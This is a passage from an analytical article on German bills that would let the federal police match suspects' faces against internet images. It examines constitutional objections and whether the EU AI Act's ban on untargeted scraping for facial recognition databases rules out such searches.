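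Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, considered the safeguards inadequate. He argued that a face search involves data that deserve special protection, and that the government was wrong to apply the Constitutional Court's rulings on video surveillance and number-plate scanners to such searches. There are good reasons to agree with him, starting with the fact that people can't change their faces as they can their number plates. A face search also compares one wanted person with pictures of everybody else, often taken years ago and in private settings, whereas a scanner compares passing cars with a list of wanted ones.

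Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch went further, saying that the government was creating the technical means to track everyone in public spaces and that people might withdraw from public life as a result. The bill does not permit such tracking, because each search must relate to a specific case. Her argument is stronger as a warning about the database that these searches may require, which a later government could use under looser rules.

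The explanatory notes contain perhaps the best argument against the bill. In the same package, the government wants to let the BKA use software to combine and analyse data the police already hold. In the notes, the government describes this analysis as an intrusive covert measure and accepts that the Constitutional Court therefore requires a serious crime. So for past crimes, it limits the analysis to offences on the § 100a list that are also serious in the individual case, and either the BKA's leadership or an official with a judge's qualifications must order it. Neither the offence limit nor the order requirement would apply to matching someone's face against the internet.

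The government could reply that police files contain far more sensitive material than public web pages, and that an analysis can reveal much more about a person than a single match. That may justify some difference. But the face search affects many more people who have nothing to do with any crime, and most of them will never learn of it. It seems unlikely that the Court would accept a lower threshold and no independent approval for such a measure, although it has not yet ruled on one like it. (Löffelmann was even more critical of the data analysis, which he thought might be the most powerful instrument that legislators had considered in 25 years.)

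By 5 December 2026 the Bundestag had apparently not held a final vote on any of the three bills. The power to use live facial recognition is in a separate law, the new Federal Police Act. Both chambers approved that act on 25 September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

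## Whether the EU AI Act allows it

Even if the Constitutional Court accepted the face search, EU law could rule out the obvious way of running it. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies directly in Germany, and a German statute cannot override it. Under certain conditions, the Act lets police compare a wanted person's face with older pictures from the internet. But it bans a particular kind of face database, and the main legal dispute is whether the search can work without one.

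### What the Act says

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping means copying content automatically. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose and using it, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It has no exception for the police, so a judge's order cannot lift it. It applies only to faces, not to voice matching.

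Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, such as cameras that check passers-by against a wanted list. It makes exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, for imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, and for suspects in listed serious crimes. A search with a stored photograph falls outside this ban, because "real-time" means capturing a face, comparing it and identifying the person without significant delay.

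The German bills exclude live material too, but only when it comes from the internet. If the police took a picture from a camera in a town square and ran it against the internet within seconds, the bills' exclusion would not apply, but Article 5(1)(h) might. The 2026 bill drops the word "subsequent" from the title of the BKA's power. In a written question in March 2026, members of the Bundestag complained that nobody had clearly defined where real time ends.

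Article 26(10) governs later searches with "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act allows under strict duties. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of objective facts directly linked to the offence. The police could therefore search for the name of the man in the jeweller's shop without authorisation, but would need it to search for his hiding place once they knew who he was.

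If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the data. Every search must be linked to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. The police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of a match alone.

The BKA's power in § 9a of the 2026 bill fits this rule badly. The BKA could look for a known suspect's hiding place without court approval, unless a body outside the EU ran the search. It would still need authorisation under the AI Act, but § 9a does not specify who would grant it for searches within the EU.

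The police very probably need not comply with Article 26(10) before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this and the other duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems, which includes remote face identification, and to 2 August 2028 for another, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement does not affect the ban on scraped databases. Article 26(10) will give asylum seekers little protection even once it applies, because its authorisation requirement covers only criminal investigations.

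### The exception for national security

Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service, examines whether this exception covers the face search. The EU's Court of Justice interprets national security narrowly, to include terrorism but not ordinary crime, even if serious.

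The word "exclusively" limits the exception further. If the BKA used the same software to look for an IS member and a burglar, the Act would apply. The research service concluded that the exception did not cover the interior ministry's June 2025 drafts as a whole, because they also allowed searches for witnesses and asylum seekers. A system that the BKA used only for its counter-terrorism power might be exempt, but a commercial service with many kinds of customers probably would not be.

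### Searching with and without a database

AlgorithmWatch commissioned a technical opinion from Dirk Lewandowski, a professor in Hamburg who studies search engines. The opinion, *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?* (Lewandowski 2025), explains that Google answers a query by searching a copy of the web that it has already collected and indexed, not the live web. A face search engine likewise searches an index of templates that it has already built.

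The index matters because it makes searches fast. Clearview says it has collected 60 billion pictures. If each template consists of 512 one-byte numbers, the templates for that many pictures would fill roughly 30 terabytes, and a few dozen large servers could compare a new face with all of them in seconds.

Without an index, the police would have to fetch and analyse all 60 billion pictures again for every wanted person. At 1,000 pictures a second, one search would take 694 days. The software would process 86.4 million pictures a day, while people were already uploading 95 million a day to Instagram alone in 2016. (Not all of those pictures show faces or are public, but Instagram is also only one platform.)

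A hundred times as many machines would cut the search to a week, but at 100 kilobytes a picture they would have to download six petabytes, about 200 times the size of the index, and repeat the download for each new suspect. Many websites would block the software long before it finished.

Lewandowski estimates that a live search of the whole web would take months or even years, and concludes that nobody can make the web's pictures usefully searchable without a database. The calculation suggests that time is not the decisive obstacle, because enough money could buy a faster search and police looking for a murderer might be willing to wait a week. The cost of starting again for each person and the resistance of websites are harder to overcome. A live search would also miss pictures that people had since deleted, which a stored copy might still contain.

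He also considered two shortcuts. The first was to retrieve data through the platforms' programming interfaces, but few platforms offer these to outsiders, and those that do restrict what can be retrieved. The second was for the police to send the photograph to an ordinary image search engine and check only the results. But Google and Bing rely on the text around a picture and on features such as colours and outlines, not on face templates. In his example with a black-and-white portrait, they returned other black-and-white portraits in similar poses, none of them of the same person.

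Three more experts, from research institutions and industry, told the research service that searching the whole internet is not practical without lasting storage, now or in the near future. They added that a neural network might store information about faces in its parameters instead of a conventional database, but that the information would still be stored. The service pointed out that investigators may accept a slow or incomplete search if they have no better lead, and that other clues can narrow the search. It had not consulted any police practitioners, so this point remains theoretical.

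### Why a database may still be legal

AlgorithmWatch (2026) argues that the revived powers violate EU law because the search needs a database that the AI Act bans. The Bundestag's research service agrees that the search needs a database but finds the claim that the Act bans it too sweeping. For the ban to apply, an AI system must also be involved and the scraping must be untargeted.

The AI condition looks like a loophole. An ordinary program can copy pictures from websites without any AI, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accept that the ban does not apply if the scraping involves no AI. The research service quotes the legal scholar Christian Rückert, who thinks that the ban therefore misses its target. (Rückert also treats the ability to adapt as a requirement for AI, whereas the Act says only that an AI system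 "may" be adaptive.)

But a facial recognition database needs templates as well as copied photographs, and the neural networks that compute the templates are clearly AI. The research service notes that older methods can measure faces without AI. They are much less accurate, so hardly anyone would choose them for billions of pictures of mixed quality.

A court could still separate the two steps, treating the copying as ordinary software and the neural network as a later addition. That would leave very little of the ban, because Clearview could avoid it with the same argument, and the legislators surely had companies like Clearview in mind.

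The meaning of "untargeted" is harder to settle. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible without focusing on particular people. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that searching images for a specific criminal counts as targeted under the guidelines. The government could therefore argue that the BKA's scraping is always targeted because the BKA always looks for a particular person. But the software cannot pick out that person's pictures without first analysing everybody else's.

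The research service distinguishes between collecting images and comparing faces. The bills require a suspicion before the police compare a face, but this does not justify collecting images indiscriminately beforehand. The collection would probably be untargeted if the police filled a database first and searched it for suspects later. The service would consider it targeted if they built a new database for each case, tailored to a particular group of people, but it doubts that the police would find this practical.

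### Searching only selected sites

In October 2024 the coalition tried to stop the police from using scraped databases. In a resolution accompanying the police bill, the *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), the Bundestag told the government to exclude software that builds face or voice databases through untargeted scraping. This went further than the AI Act, whose ban on such scraping does not cover voices. The police were to search only platforms, domains or other parts of the internet directly connected to the purpose of the investigation.

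Such a search can work. Suppose investigators have a photograph of a suspected IS member and know of 20 public propaganda channels with 200,000 pictures in total. Software that compared 100 pictures a second could check them all in about 33 minutes and delete each one immediately after comparing it.

In the jeweller's shop robbery, by contrast, nothing in the photograph of the robber points to a particular website, and a search of "social media" would again involve billions of pictures. The same problem arises in Daniela Klette's case. A journalist found pictures of her with a capoeira group in Berlin, but investigators would have had to know about her hobby to look there.

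Choosing a website also does not limit the search to particular people. If the police copied every public picture on Instagram, they would use only one source but collect the faces of a vast number of people for no reason connected with them. The Commission warns that someone could evade the ban by defining a group too broadly, and some legal scholars would call the scraping untargeted if the group is large and unspecific enough. A search under the resolution would probably be lawful if the police chose their sources narrowly, but it would find far fewer people than PimEyes does.

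The resolution did not bind the government legally, and § 9a of the 2026 bill contains no such limit on sources.

### Storing pictures temporarily

The October 2024 text mentioned only matching and left any storage of pictures to the ordinance. The 2026 bill, which requires no ordinance, also expressly allows the BKA to collect pictures. In the notes on § 9a, the Bundesregierung explains that the BKA may store the pictures temporarily as reference data, but only for the case at hand. The BKA must then delete whatever yields no lead, including the technical extracts its software made from the pictures.

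Temporary storage does not by itself avoid the ban. The European Commission says a facial recognition database can be temporary, and Lewandowski also considers the length of storage irrelevant. A German ordinance could not change the meaning of an EU rule. Deletion might help show that the BKA had collected the pictures for one particular case, and so that the scraping was targeted.

If the BKA deletes everything, it must download the billions of pictures again for the next case. Keeping them to save the effort would create a lasting database. Temporary storage is therefore a credible answer for the 20 propaganda channels but not for the whole internet.

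At the September 2026 hearing, Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch predicted that the deletion duties would achieve nothing and said people would have to assume the database contained their faces. Her prediction is most convincing if an outside company runs the search, because the BKA would delete its own results while the company kept its collection.

### Using somebody else's database

Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, defended this arrangement at the hearing. Koever reports that Link said using services such as PimEyes would spare the authorities from collecting and storing public pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Link thus largely conceded AlgorithmWatch's point about a database built by the police. Koever objects that such companies violate the AI Act with their own collections, so the BKA would be relying on their violation.

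Whether the BKA would also violate the Act depends on what it means to "use" a system that builds a database. On the narrow reading, the ban applies only to whoever builds the database. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that Article 5(1)(e) covers the steps before facial recognition, while Article 5(1)(h) deals with recognition separately. An officer who uploads a photograph to PimEyes does not create or expand the database. The legislators could have banned the use of scraped databases outright, but they banned the use of systems that build them.

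On the wider reading, the officer does use such a system. PimEyes collects pictures, computes templates and searches them as parts of one service, and its customers cannot search without relying on the other two steps. The purpose of the ban supports this reading, because the legislators wanted to protect privacy and spare people the feeling of constant surveillance. If police could pay for searches in a banned database, they would help to finance it.

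The narrow reading seems slightly stronger on the wording alone. The word "use" would still have a purpose, since it would cover a police force that bought scraping software and ran it. But this reading would oddly allow the police to buy from a company what the company could not lawfully offer.

Even if the BKA won this argument, it would still need a legal basis in data protection law. The Commission takes the view in its guidelines that this law provides none for such scraping or for using the resulting databases. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview unlawfully, although the police had not built its database.

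PimEyes appears to be based outside the EU, so under the German bill the BKA could use it only in national security cases and not to find the robber. An EU company could run that search, but it would itself have to comply with the ban. Moving the database abroad would not necessarily avoid the ban, since the AI Act also covers foreign providers if somebody uses their systems' output in the EU.

In national security cases, asking a non-EU police force to run the search might be the safest choice under the AI Act. Article 2(4) exempts non-EU authorities that use AI in police cooperation with EU states, provided there are adequate safeguards for people's rights. An American agency with access to Clearview could perhaps search for an IS suspect on the BKA's behalf, although data protection law might still prohibit this.

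### What a court would have to decide

Neither government explained how its plan would comply with the ban. The coalition declared the proposal compatible with EU law in the Bundestag's 2024 police bill, but did not analyse the AI Act. The 2026 bill contains a similar one-sentence declaration. Its notes on data analysis cover the Act's rules on risk management, training data and human oversight, but its notes on § 9a do not mention the Act. The government can hardly have overlooked the problem, because the written question of March 2026 cited Lewandowski's opinion and the research service's paper.

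A court would probably not reject § 9a as a whole under the AI Act, since the BKA could use it for lawful searches, such as the search of the propaganda channels. A dispute is more likely to start over a particular product, when a defendant challenges a match or a regulator inspects the software. The court or regulator would then need to know who collected the pictures, whether the templates existed before the case began, and what happened to them afterwards.

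If the BKA had collected the pictures itself, the court would have to decide whether analysing everyone else's face counts as "targeted" when the police are looking for one suspect, and whether copying the pictures and computing the templates count as one AI system. If it had bought the search from a company, the court would have to decide whether a customer "uses" the system that built the database. A German court could refer these questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say. The research service knew of no ruling by the EU courts on the AI Act when it finished its paper in January 2026.
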